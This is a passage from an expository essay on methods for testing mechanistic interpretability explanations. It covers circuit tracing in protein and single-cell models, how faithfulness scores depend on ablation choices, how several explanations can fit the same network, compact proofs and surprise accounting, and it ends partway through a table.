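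Even with a score of 95%, much more than 5% of the mechanism could be missing, because much of the improvement from 6.0 to 2.2 may come from simple regularities that any model learns early in training. If a much smaller model trained on the same data also had an error of 2.2, the explanation would account for none of the large model's advantage over it. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI made this kind of comparison in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders* (2024). When they replaced some of GPT-4's activations with an autoencoder's reconstruction, GPT-4's error rose to that of a model trained with about 10% as much computing power.

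The choice of ablation can also inflate the percentage. If the model predicts amino acids and we measure error in natural logarithms, assigning equal probabilities to all 20 amino acids gives an error of ln 20, or about 3.0, so an ablated model with an error of 6.0 is much worse than assigning equal probabilities. If we use 3.0 instead of 6.0 as the baseline, the same explanation recovers 0.8 / 1.0, or 80%. Reporting the three errors alongside the percentage would let readers make such comparisons.

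### ProtoMech and the circuits of ESM-2

Tsui, Talreja and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Circuit Tracing via Cross-layer Transcoders*, a paper from the machine learning conference ICML, come closest to testing a whole mechanism in a scientific model. They studied the same six-layer version of ESM-2 that Simon and Zou catalogued. Their method, ProtoMech, replaces the MLP in every layer with a *transcoder*, a second network that learns to produce the MLP's output from its input by way of sparse features. In a *cross-layer* transcoder, the features of earlier layers contribute as well:

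ŷₗ = W₁→ₗ a₁ + W₂→ₗ a₂ + … + Wₗ→ₗ aₗ + bₗ

ŷₗ is the reconstructed output of the MLP in layer l, aₖ holds the features of layer k, each W is a matrix of learned weights and bₗ is a constant. Every layer has 3,200 features, of which 16 are active for each amino acid.

Tsui and colleagues trained a classifier on ESM-2's last MLP output to decide whether a protein belongs to a given family. When they gave the classifier ProtoMech's version of that output instead, the average F1 score fell from 0.92 to 0.82, which is 89% of the original. To find a circuit for each family, they ranked the features by their estimated influence on the classifier and added them in groups of 32. The circuits averaged 150 of the 19,200 features and an F1 of 0.73, or 79% of the original. On a second task, predicting how mutations affect a protein's function, the full set of features kept 82% of the original performance,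 and circuits of about 167 features kept 74%.

This is the faithfulness test, one of Wang and colleagues' three. The circuits are impressively small, but the 79% is weaker evidence than it seems, because the search stopped once a circuit reached 70% of ESM-2's score. The percentage also has no baseline. Each family's data had four non-members for every member, so a classifier that accepted every protein would have an F1 of 0.33 and "recover" 36% of ESM-2's score. The circuits recover about 68% when measured from that baseline.

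The replacement covers only part of ESM-2. Tsui and colleagues kept the original model's attention outputs during the test, and performance dropped substantially when they recalculated attention from ProtoMech's reconstructions. Since only attention moves information between amino acids, the circuits can show what happens at each position but not how ESM-2 combines information from distant parts of the protein. The behaviour being explained is also the output of an added classifier, not one of ESM-2's own predictions about missing amino acids.

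Some circuits did better than the full model. On families where ESM-2's F1 was below 0.5, ESM-2 averaged 0.39 and the circuits averaged 0.43. On the function task, 37% of the circuits beat ESM-2. Tsui and colleagues suggest that the sparse features filter out noise, which could make the circuits useful for prediction. But outperforming ESM-2 is a flaw in an explanation of it, because an accurate account of a model has to reproduce its mistakes. By Wang and colleagues' definition, a circuit that scores above the full model is as unfaithful as one that scores below it by the same amount.

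The study didn't test completeness, so another set of features might have the same effect. It didn't test minimality either, since adding 32 features at a time does not show that each one is needed. Tsui and colleagues' diagrams for individual proteins do suggest specific hypotheses. In protein kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other proteins, a first-layer feature for the amino acid arginine feeds into a third-layer feature for the HRD motif, a short sequence in the active site. Layer 5 then has features for the site that binds ATP and for a loop that holds ATP in place. One could test the link between arginine and the HRD motif by removing the arginine feature's contribution from ESM-2 itself and checking whether the model's activations still show the motif.

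Even if the transcoder closely matched ESM-2's outputs, it might reach them through different steps. Its cross-layer weights let a first-layer feature write directly to the last layer, whereas ESM-2 might need several MLPs in sequence to do the same. The transcoder also has about 28 million weights, 3.5 times as many as the model it replaces. *Circuit Tracing in Autoregressive Protein Language Models* extends the method to ProGen3, which generates new proteins.

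### Circuit maps of Geneformer and scGPT

*Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (Kendiukhov, 2026) maps far more connections in two models of gene expression, Geneformer and scGPT. Geneformer receives the genes of a single cell in order of expression, while scGPT also receives expression values. Kendiukhov removed one sparse autoencoder feature at a time and recorded how every feature in later layers changed. The map includes a link if the change averaged more than half a standard deviation (an effect size d above 0.5) and went in the same direction in over 70% of cells.

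Kendiukhov removed 120 features with clear biological labels from Geneformer and reported 52,116 links, although the totals for the four source layers add up to 164,872. For scGPT, Kendiukhov reported 31,380 links from 90 features. In both models, about 53% of the links between labelled features connected features that shared a biological annotation. In Geneformer, this share rose to about 69% when the features came from an autoencoder trained on several tissues, regardless of which cells the model received. A comparison with randomly paired features would help show how much of this agreement is due to broad labels.

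Kendiukhov ran none of the three circuit tests here. Removing a feature from an intact model can show that it influences later features, but not that a chosen set of features is enough to produce a behaviour. The map has no defined output to reproduce, so we can't yet tell whether it is complete.

A second study, *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (Kendiukhov, 2026), was not limited to labelled features. It traced all 4,065 features in layer 5 of Geneformer that were active often enough, and found 1,393,850 links to three later layers. The paper reports this as a 27-fold increase over the earlier 52,116 links, which it attributes to 30 features. The earlier paper attributes them to 120 features in four layers. The new map also used 20 cells per feature instead of 200, so the two totals are not directly comparable.

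With so few cells, some links will be accidental. The study compared about 56 million pairs of features and linked 2.5% of them. If the changes were pure noise from cell to cell, between 1% and 2% of pairs would pass both thresholds, assuming d is the average change divided by its spread. The real share of pairs linked by accident is probably lower because many features are inactive in most cells, but the study has no control that would measure it. Liu and colleagues had such a control for the pairwise representation in ESMFold, where removing a real feature had a larger effect than their strictest artificial change in 88% of cases.

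The links are unevenly distributed, and 72 features have more than 1,000 each. Of the 20 most connected features, 8 have no biological label. Kendiukhov concludes that tracing only labelled features would miss much of what matters in the network, which is a good reason to trace them all. But unlabelled features are not overrepresented among the most connected, since they make up 40% of the top 20 and 46% of all the features traced.

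Kendiukhov also removed features in combination and compared the joint effect with the sum of the separate ones:

R = |d_ABC| / (|d_A| + |d_B| + |d_C|)

R averaged 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets of features from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov interprets this as redundancy that increases as more features are removed, and adds that the model has no logic gates that need several features at once. The table shows the results that simple two-part networks would produce, where an effect of 1 means complete loss of the output.

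| How the parts work together | Effect of removing A | Effect of removing B | Effect of removing both | Joint effect / sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each supplies half the output | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | Far above 1 |
| Both are necessary | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| A feeds B, which produces the output | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

We would expect a gate that needs both parts to give a ratio below 1, so the experiment can't rule such gates out. A ratio below 1 also fits a chain, which is plausible because each triplet took its features from layers 0, 5 and 11. True backups, as in the toy network, would give a ratio above 1, but Kendiukhov found only 7 such cases among 5,000. The results show that the features' effects overlap, but this is not good evidence that one feature can stand in for another.

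Neither this experiment nor the exhaustive map is one of the three circuit tests. Removing triplets comes closest to a test of completeness, but a full completeness test would also require removing the same features from a proposed circuit running alone.

### Why the same circuit can get different scores

Every score described so far depends on what the experimenter puts in place of the missing parts. In *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (2024), Miller, Chughtai and Saunders re-tested published circuits from language models, including Wang and colleagues', and found that seemingly minor changes in the ablation could greatly alter the scores. An experimenter can use zeros, averages or values from another input, and can replace a component's whole output or cut only its connections to particular later components. Miller and colleagues conclude that a faithfulness score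 reflects these choices as well as the circuit.

The choice of dataset for computing the average matters because an average still carries information. Suppose a team proposes a circuit for hairpins in ESMFold and replaces the rest of the trunk with its average activations. If the average comes from proteins that all have a tight turn at the marked position, the disabled parts continue to signal a turn, and the circuit can pass without detecting one. With an average over all kinds of proteins, the circuit has to detect the turn itself. The two tests require the circuit to do different tasks, so neither score is the correct one in general.

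Later studies confirm that scores depend on technical choices, and some propose remedies. *Optimal Ablation for Interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) replaces a part with the constant that harms performance least, so that the measured damage comes from losing information and not from an unsuitable replacement value. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found that resampling the inputs or changing the settings of a leading automatic method could make it return quite different circuits.

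The size of a circuit also depends on the units it is built from. Arora and colleagues looked for circuits that make verbs agree with their subjects in the language model Llama 3.1 8B. Circuits built from the activations inside the MLPs were about 100 times smaller than those built from the MLPs' outputs. A better method of ranking neurons, which also did best on a benchmark of circuit-finding methods, needed about 200 neurons for nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness. A claim that a behaviour "uses 200 parts" therefore means little without the type of part and how the parts were selected.

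Some researchers hope to avoid having to choose an ablation by predicting a network's behaviour from its weights. Those who use ablation should publish enough detail for readers to see how much the result depends on their choices. For the hairpin circuit, the team should report the replacement values, the proteins they came from and the connections cut, and repeat the test with at least one other reasonable ablation. Scores for random circuits of the same size would show how demanding the test was. The team should also report how often the circuit and ESMFold agree on individual proteins.

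With illustrative numbers, such a report might state that the circuit agreed with ESMFold on 95% of test proteins when the other parts took average values from helices, and on 83% when they took values from random proteins. Random circuits of the same size agreed on 55%. Agreement fell to 61% when the team removed the worst combination of features they found from both the circuit and the full trunk. A reader could conclude that the circuit contains much of what ESMFold uses to choose between hairpins and helices, that some of its success depends on the other parts behaving as they do for helices, and that it probably lacks at least one backup.

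## When several explanations pass the same tests

Suppose a second team proposes a different hairpin circuit that also agrees with ESMFold on 95% of the test proteins. If the two accounts contradict each other, at least one is wrong, and the scores can't show which. One team may have found the full explanation, but neither has shown that its account is the full explanation.

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied how often several explanations pass the same tests. They used networks small enough for a computer to check the possible explanations one by one.

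### The many explanations of a tiny network

Their first example is a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three neurons each, and one output. They trained it to compute XOR ("exclusive or"), which is 1 when exactly one input is 1. They then looked for explanations using two methods that researchers also use on large models.

One strategy is to find a circuit first and interpret it afterwards. Méloux and colleagues tested every possible part of the network with the rest removed, and found 85 circuits that could still compute XOR. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates, such as AND and OR, that fitted the neurons' activations. They found 535.8 interpretations per circuit on average, or about 45,500 in total.

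The other strategy is to choose an algorithm first and then look for it in the network. Méloux and colleagues counted 56 ways to build XOR from AND, OR and NOT, and tested two of them. One computes (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and the other computes (A AND NOT B) OR (B AND NOT A). They searched for groups of neurons that could stand for the intermediate steps, and tested each match with interchange interventions. They found 159 mappings with perfect scores, including some for each algorithm.

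Larger networks had more explanations. With two neurons in each hidden layer, the median number of explanations was 38 for the circuit-first search and 8 for the algorithm-first search. With five neurons, the medians were 910,000 and 3,700. Training a network to compute several gates at once lowered these numbers, but only up to four gates. A bigger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones had 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone.

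Many of these explanations are compatible with each other. Suppose a neuron holds the sum a + b, which can be 0, 1 or 2. The neuron computes OR if we count 1 and 2 as "on", and AND if we count only 2. Both readings are correct but incomplete, and describing the neuron as a sum covers both.

Two circuits can also both be right if the network has a backup mechanism for the same task. Other circuits differ only in that one includes an unnecessary part. A minimality test would rule out the circuit with the extra part, but *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) points out that finding minimal circuits takes too much computation in large networks.

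The two XOR algorithms are harder to reconcile because they have different intermediate steps. Unless the network runs both, at least one is wrong, even though both score perfectly.

Large models have the problem too, though perhaps less severely. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tested every subset of the neuron groups that a typical study would report, in language models from three families. Alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. Changing the examples or settings of a circuit search can also produce circuits that do different things. When *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven choices in the analysis, the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable.

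### When the mapping does the computing

The algorithm-first strategy depends on a mapping between the network's activations and the algorithm's variables. Researchers seldom expect a variable to be stored in particular neurons, so they train a mapping that rewrites the activations in new coordinates. To intervene, they change some coordinates and convert the result back into activations. A powerful mapping can itself perform part of the algorithm during these conversions.

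Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) give an example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. The task is to look at two pairs of objects and answer 1 if both pairs match or neither does. The proposed algorithm has two intermediate variables. B₁ is 1 if the first pair matches, and B₂ is 1 if the second does. The answer is 1 if B₁ = B₂.

A different system calculates the answer directly from all four objects, stores it as D₂ and copies D₂ to the output. It also calculates D₁, which is 1 if the first pair matches, but never uses it. Nothing in this system represents whether the second pair matches. But a mapping can set B₁ = D₁ and define B₂ as 1 whenever D₁ = D₂. The table shows what happens when the first pair matches and the second does not.

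| | Proposed algorithm | System with the mapping |
|---|---|---|
| Normal run | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 0, answer 0 | D₁ = 1, D₂ = 0, answer 0 |
| Experimenter changes B₁ to 0 | B₁ = 0, B₂ = 0, answer 1 | Mapping sets D₁ to 0 and D₂ to 1, answer 1 |
| Experimenter changes B₂ to 1 | B₁ = 1, B₂ = 1, answer 1 | Mapping keeps D₁ at 1 and sets D₂ to 1, answer 1 |

The answers match every time, so the algorithm passes the test. But in the second row, the mapping compares the new B₁ with B₂, finds them equal and writes the answer into D₂. The system does not make this comparison. If the experimenter changed only D₁, the output would stay the same.

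Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this trick works very generally. If the mapping can be as complex as we like, a perfect match exists between any algorithm and any network that meets five conditions:

- The possible inputs are countable, as sentences are.
- Every layer preserves all the information about the input.
- Every layer has some activations that would produce each possible output.
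- The network has room for the algorithm's steps in the right order.
- The network solves the task.

In outline, the mapping can recover the network's input from its activations, compute the algorithm's output after the intervention, and select activations that produce that output.

The last condition rules out untrained networks, but in experiments the mappings worked on those too. Sutter and colleagues used a version of the task where a language model chooses between two names. With a complex mapping, an algorithm for this task matched language models with random weights 100% of the time, although these models cannot do the task. One Pythia model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but the most complex mapping gave a nearly perfect match at every stage of training.

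### Feature dictionaries that change between runs

Sparse autoencoders raise the same problem for features. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of an autoencoder's features reappear when researchers retrain it from a different random seed. Common features with a clear meaning tend to reappear, while rare ones vary. Leask and colleagues argued in 2025 that features are not the basic units of a model, because they change with the size of the dictionary and researchers can merge features from different dictionaries. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) found that 93.3% of features matched between runs in a dictionary of only 15, compared with about 30% in an earlier study of large dictionaries.

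Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, studied what happens to the features that disappear when the seed changes. They trained 96 autoencoders on the same layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features and a different seed. They counted two features as the same if the cosine similarity of their directions was at least 0.7. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in no more than 5%.

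An unstable feature may still describe something real. Suppose a protein model represents which way an amino acid faces around a helix as an angle in a two-dimensional plane. One autoencoder might cover the plane with three features at 0°, 120° and 240°, and another with features at 60°, 180° and 300°. The closest features in the two dictionaries are 60° apart, with a cosine of 0.5, so none would count as a match. But both sets span the same plane, which is what the model uses to represent the amino acid's direction.

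Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features from one run occupied nearly the same subspace as those from another. They also tested the idea on artificial data with 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a shared plane. The features in the plane reappeared about a quarter of the time, while the other 80 reappeared in almost every run. They do not claim that every unstable feature in a real model arises this way.

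The stable features also mattered more to GPT-2's predictions. Removing them did much more damage than removing four times as many unstable features, a ratio chosen because unstable features are active less often. When the researchers trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, the share of stable features fell sharply, though many features still had plausible descriptions. Retraining the autoencoder is therefore a useful check on a feature catalogue, since it can reveal errors that are easy to miss when the labels are convincing.

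When a circuit is made of features, two teams could publish different lists of parts for the same mechanism. They should compare the subspaces their features span before concluding that they disagree.

### Allowing only simple mappings

One response to the unrestricted-mapping result is to allow only linear mappings, which can rotate or stretch the activations but cannot carry out logical steps like comparing D₁ and D₂. Some evidence suggests that this helps. In Sutter and colleagues' tests, a linear mapping came close to a perfect match only in the fully trained language model. Geiger and colleagues describe a network trained on the two-pairs task in which a simple rotation was enough to reveal the algorithm's variables.

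Allowing only linear mappings can also miss variables that a network stores in nonlinear ways. Geiger and colleagues describe small recurrent networks that learned to repeat sequences. In these networks, the direction of a vector records which symbol appeared, and its length records the symbol's position.

Linear mappings can also give false matches. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical language model with one activation for the gender of a sentence's subject and one for whether the subject is singular or plural. The model uses only the second, to choose between "is" and "are". For example, "the man" could give the activations (−1, −1) and "the woman" (1, −1), where −1 in the second place means singular.

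An experimenter replaces the component of "the man" along the diagonal direction (1, 1) with the corresponding component of "the woman". The activations for "the man" change from (−1, −1) to (0, 0). The second activation has moved halfway towards plural, although both subjects were singular. A mapping that also stretches the space can move it all the way to plural, which makes it look as if the model makes verbs plural when the subject is a woman.

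The researchers trained such a mapping on a real language model, and it did shift the verbs in this way. That result is hard to believe, but they found a more plausible case in Llama 3.1 8B. A benchmark had suggested that models add two-digit numbers with a "carry" variable. In 27 + 64 = 91, the carry is 1, so changing it to 0 should give 81. With their mapping, they found two dimensions in which they could make this kind of change. But when they removed both dimensions, the model's accuracy fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Other parts of the model may have compensated, so this doesn't prove that the model ignores those dimensions.

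As further evidence, the direction that separated sums with a carry from sums without one was at right angles to the direction that changed the answer. The two directions largely agreed for the subject's grammatical number, a variable the model probably does use. Anyone who finds a variable with a linear mapping can make the same comparison. Restricting the mapping makes false matches less likely, but a high score still needs these checks.

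### Predictions that separate the rivals

A correct account should also work on cases that played no part in finding it. In a 2025 study, Sutter and colleagues trained a mapping on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names. Its accuracy was low, apparently because it had learned details of the training sentences.

New inputs alone are not enough, though. The mapping in the table works for every possible input, and the parasite features worked on held-out sentences. An intervention for which the rival explanations predict different results is more informative. For the neuron that holds a + b, 1 and 2 are equivalent under the OR reading, while 0 and 1 are equivalent under the AND reading. An experimenter can replace a 0 with a 1, then a 1 with a 2, and see whether the output changes each time. If both replacements change the output, the network uses the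 sum itself and neither reading is adequate.

The two hairpin teams could do something similar. Suppose one team claims that ESMFold needs the signal for a tight turn only until it has aligned the strands, and the other claims that it needs the signal throughout. Removing the signal after alignment would test both claims, if the altered activations stay within their normal range. This seems to me the best available remedy, because it can show that one of the accounts is wrong.

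### Levels, retraining and usefulness

Sometimes we don't need to choose between two explanations, because they describe the same network at different levels. The two stages of folding could be a correct outline of ESMFold, OpenFold and Boltz-1 even if each model calculates distances differently. Méloux and colleagues note a related case in physics, where the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

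This doesn't resolve the XOR results, since Méloux and colleagues deliberately compared explanations of the same behaviour at the same level. One way to check whether two accounts are compatible is to try to derive one from the other. The sum a + b determines both A OR B and A AND B. But A OR B doesn't determine A AND NOT B, so these two steps belong to different accounts.

Researchers could also require an explanation to still hold after retraining. This works well when they retrain an autoencoder, because the network being explained stays the same. But retraining the network itself can change its mechanism. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (2026) describes 30 recurrent networks that learned to track, with 100% accuracy, whether a sequence contains an odd or even number of 1s. The smallest group of units that carried the answer had two members in 10 networks, three in 19 and four in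 one. A correct account of one network's two-unit circuit would therefore fail in most of the other networks.

Sometimes a more abstract account holds across networks that differ in their details. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) cites networks trained to combine the elements of mathematical groups, such as the rotations of a shape. These networks consistently used the same type of algorithm, but the representations they learned varied with the random seed. Stability across retrained networks is good evidence for a general claim about a type of model, but a claim about one network doesn't require it.

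A last option is to stop looking for a single explanation and accept any account that lets us predict and control the model. Méloux and colleagues consider this reasonable if researchers state their goals. For example, an engineer who only wants to change a model's verbs could use a parasite feature. But such a feature can fail without warning because it depends on a connection that the model doesn't normally use. This option also means giving up on a full explanation.

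### Choosing by explanatory virtues

When no available experiment can distinguish between two explanations, scientists often prefer the simpler or more general one. *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) lists *explanatory virtues* based on such preferences, which are properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. The paper was partly a response to two published explanations of the same model that proposed incompatible mechanisms. The table gives some of the main virtues, where E is an explanation and P(x | E) is the probability that E gives to the data x.

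| Virtue | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | E fits the data that researchers used to develop it | P(x_old \| E) |
| Fruitfulness | E fits data that they did not have at the time | P(x_new \| E) |
| Co-explanation | E accounts for observations together better than one at a time | log P(all x \| E) − Σ log P(each x \| E) |
| Simplicity | E is short or contains few parts | Number of parts, length in bits, or length of the shortest program that generates E |
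| Falsifiability | Some possible result would count against E | None |
| Lawfulness | E appeals to general principles about neural networks | None |
| Hard to vary | Small changes to E make it worse | E is at a local maximum of log P(x_old \| E) − k(E), where k is complexity |

Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important criteria for choosing between explanations. Fruitfulness counts against the mapping that failed on new names. Simplicity counts against complex mappings in general, as long as the explanation's length includes the mapping. In the two-pairs example, "the system calculates the answer and copies it to the output" is shorter than the proposed algorithm plus the mapping it needs.

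Simplicity and accuracy can favour different accounts. Suppose one account of the hairpin decision takes 50 bits to write down and gives ESMFold's actual prediction a probability of 0.8 for each protein. A second account adds more rules, takes 150 bits and gives a probability of 0.9. We can compare them using the formula for "hard to vary", with logarithms to base 2 so that both terms are in bits:

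| | Simple account | Detailed account |
|---|---|---|
| 500 proteins | −161 − 50 = −211 | −76 − 150 = −226 |
| 2,000 proteins | −644 − 50 = −694 | −304 − 150 = −454 |

Under the formula, the simple account scores better with 500 proteins and the detailed one scores better with 2,000, although neither the accounts nor ESMFold has changed. With only 500 proteins, the extra rules do not improve the fit enough to offset their added length. Preferring the simple account is then sensible caution about what to believe, but it does not show that the network lacks the extra rules.

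The formula also depends on the language we write the explanation in. An account in terms of sums may be shorter than one in terms of logic gates, or the reverse, depending on which operations count as basic. An explanation only has to be at a local maximum, meaning it scores higher than its close variants, so two very different explanations can both qualify.

A trained network may also be more complicated than its task requires. In GPT-2, the simpler circuit for choosing names left out the backup heads. Méloux and colleagues found that they could not single out one explanation by simplicity, even in their tiny networks, and they question whether one extra neuron is a good reason to reject an entirely different explanation. Simplicity is a reasonable way to decide which explanation to test first, but a team that relies on it to make the final choice should name the other explanations it could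 not rule out.

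## Deciding whether anything is left unexplained

An explanation that is better than every known alternative may still leave part of the network unexplained. Some researchers have proposed stricter standards that would expose such gaps, but so far only explanations of very small networks have met them. Past work on modular addition, a simple task, shows how easily a gap can go unnoticed.

### Modular addition

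In modular addition, the count restarts from zero when it reaches a fixed number p, like the hours on a clock. With p = 12, for example, 9 + 5 = 2. In 2023, Nanda and colleagues worked out an algorithm that a one-layer transformer uses for this task. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (Yip, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) describes that work and fills in a missing part.

The network turns each number a into a point on a circle, (cos ka, sin ka). The frequency k is a multiple of 2π/p and determines how many times the numbers from 0 to p − 1 wind around the circle. The network then multiplies the coordinates of the two points, which has the effect of adding their angles:

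cos(ka) cos(kb) − sin(ka) sin(kb) = cos(k(a + b))

At each frequency k, a possible answer c gets the score cos(k(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is the correct sum. The network uses several frequencies because a wrong answer can score close to the top at one frequency but is unlikely to at all of them. Researchers call this the "clock" algorithm.

Later in 2023, Zhong and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that similar networks can learn a different method. If the attention is constant, so that both numbers always get the same weight, the network may average the two points instead of multiplying their coordinates. On a clock face, 1 and 3 lie at 30° and 90°, and the point midway between them lies at 60°. Doubling that angle gives 120°, which is 4 o'clock. The scores in this "pizza" algorithm are

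|cos(k(a − b)/2)| cos(k(a + b − c))

where the first factor is the distance of the midpoint from the centre of the circle. Numbers on opposite sides, such as 1 and 7, have their midpoint at the centre. It has no direction to double, so the method fails for them at that frequency.

Yip and colleagues point out that neither account explained how the MLP computes its output. Nanda and colleagues described the features that enter and leave the MLP. Zhong and colleagues ran it on every possible input and confirmed that it doubles the angle, but a complete table of inputs and outputs only redescribes the behaviour.

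To find out how the doubling works, Yip and colleagues studied a pizza network with p = 59 and 512 neurons in its MLP. Each neuron applies ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Most neurons responded almost entirely to a single frequency. A neuron's weights also define an angle φ for its input and another for its output, and the output angle was almost exactly 2φ. The angles were spread fairly evenly around the circle. These regularities suggested that the neurons together approximate an integral:

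∫ ReLU[cos(k(a + b)/2 + φ)] cos(kc + 2φ) dφ = ⅔ cos(k(a + b − c)), with φ running from −π to π

Each neuron contributes the area of one thin rectangle under the curve, as when approximating an integral by hand. Adding up the rectangles doubles the angle, from k(a + b)/2 on the left side to k(a + b) on the right. Yip and colleagues found the same pattern in another 150 transformers.

They then used the integral to calculate a limit on the MLP's error from its weights, without running the MLP on all 59² = 3,481 pairs of numbers. The limit was non-trivial in the sense that the error is provably smaller than the quantity the MLP computes. That is a modest requirement, but meeting it with a list of the MLP's outputs would have taken more computation.

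Their work also explained why the scores of supposed pizza networks looked more like those of the clock algorithm. The networks use secondary frequencies, each twice one of the main ones, to compensate where the pizza method fails. This helps because two points that are opposite at one frequency coincide at double that frequency.

After the first paper, modular addition was still only partly explained. Researchers had an algorithm that people could follow and a description of the features at each stage, but the algorithm did not hold for all similar networks, and no one had explained the MLP. The mismatch in the scores was a sign that part of the pizza account was missing too, although this could not be seen from the answers alone. Before calling a model fully explained, researchers should check whether they can derive each component's output from its weights or have only recorded it. They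 should also compare the account with the network's full scores, not just its final answers.

### Compact proofs

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) introduced the idea of testing an explanation by what it lets us prove, in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They use an explanation to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. A good explanation gives a bound close to the true accuracy and a short proof, with length measured by the amount of calculation the proof requires.

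One can prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy without understanding the network, either by running it on every input, which gives the exact accuracy but takes a very long time, or by proving that the accuracy is at least zero, which is quick but useless. An explanation helps by reducing the number of cases to check without loosening the bound too much.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, each from a different random seed, to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks had one attention head and no MLP, and were right 99.92% of the time on average. The attention head gives larger numbers more attention and copies the number that gets the most. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its attention by about 3.4, so 40 gets nearly 12 times as much attention as 38.

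The researchers tested 102 ways of turning this account into a proof. The table shows four of them, with the accuracy each one guarantees on average.

| What the proof uses | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the network's internals; runs every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| The division into attention, copying and a direct path, each checked case by case | 34 million | 95.3% |
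| How attention and copying work | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with simplified versions of the attention and direct-path weights | 2 million | 61.0% |

The proof with 34 million calculations relies on the fact that the order of the numbers hardly matters, so it only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers (the largest, the last and one other). This makes it about four million times shorter than running every input, and lowers the accuracy it can guarantee by less than five percentage points.

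The shorter proofs use more of the explanation but guarantee less, because the explanation is not exactly true of the networks. A guarantee of 70% means that the proof cannot rule out errors on the other 30% of inputs, even though the networks get nearly all of those right. It does not mean that the explanation covers 70% of the behaviour.

The loss comes mainly from small unexplained errors adding up. Unlike an ordinary ablation test, a proof must cover the case where the unexplained parts take the most damaging values. Suppose the right answer leads the next best by 1 point, and ten unexplained components can each raise or lower this lead by 0.2 points. If the components are unrelated, their effects partly cancel and typically total about 0.2 × √10 = 0.63 points, so the right answer usually stays ahead. But in the worst case all ten lower the lead, by 2 points in total, so the proof can't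 guarantee the right answer.

A weak guarantee is hard to interpret because it could come from an important mechanism that the researchers missed or from many small deviations that rarely matter. Gross and colleagues call these deviations *compounding structureless errors*. In a network with more layers, the errors from one layer can also grow in the next.

According to Ayonrinde and Jaburi, researchers can use compact proofs to grade any causal-mechanistic explanation, whatever method produced it. The proof needs a precise statement of which inputs it covers, and this is harder to give for a scientific model. The four-number task has about 17 million inputs, all equally likely. But there are about 10¹³⁰ possible sequences of 100 amino acids, and no formula specifies which of them occur in nature. A team could restrict its proof to a fixed list of proteins, but then it could run the model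 on the list instead.

### Explanations as estimates

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research organisation, replaces the guarantee with an estimate. ARC's *AlgZoo* (January 2026) proposes that explaining a trained network amounts to producing a *mechanistic estimate* of its loss, the error that training was meant to reduce. Its examples estimate accuracy, which is closely related. An estimate is mechanistic if it is derived from the network's structure rather than from a sample of its answers.

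ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) illustrates the difference with a network that takes n yes-or-no inputs. Suppose a first look at its structure suggests an average output of 0, but the network outputs 1 on each of 100 test inputs. Treating these inputs as a sample gives an estimate of about 1. A mechanistic estimate would be only 100/2ⁿ, because the test results change the estimate only for those 100 of the 2ⁿ possible inputs. To justify an estimate of 1, someone has to find what in the weights makes the network always output 1.

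ARC's estimates usually treat the unexplained parts of a network as independent unless there is a reason to think otherwise. In the example with ten components, this gives a typical error of 0.63 points rather than 2. Small deviations no longer ruin the result, but the estimate can be wrong if the components are related in a way nobody noticed. *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (Wu, 2024) applies this approach to a network that finds the largest of several numbers, a task like the one Gross and colleagues used.

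ARC judges these estimates in two ways, by how much surprise they leave and by whether they beat random sampling.

### Counting surprise

*Surprise accounting* measures how unexpected a network's performance is, in bits. An event with a probability of 1 in 2ⁿ has a surprise of n bits. The total for an explanation is the surprise of the facts it relies on plus the surprise of the network's performance once we know those facts.

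A toy network takes three inputs, each +1 or −1, and outputs the sign of w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃, where each weight is also +1 or −1. Its task is to output the majority value among the inputs. After training, all three weights are +1, and the network is right on all eight possible inputs. Someone who knows nothing about the network would give each answer a 50% chance of being right, so eight right answers have a surprise of 8 bits.

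Suppose an explanation specifies only that w₁ and w₂ are positive. Each sign could have been positive or negative, so specifying both takes 2 bits. These signs account for the answers to the four inputs where x₁ and x₂ agree, because x₃ can't change the result there, whatever its weight. Each answer to the other four inputs still seems equally likely to be either value, so specifying those answers takes another 4 bits.

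| Explanation | Surprise of its facts | Surprise left over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 bits | 8 bits | 8 bits |
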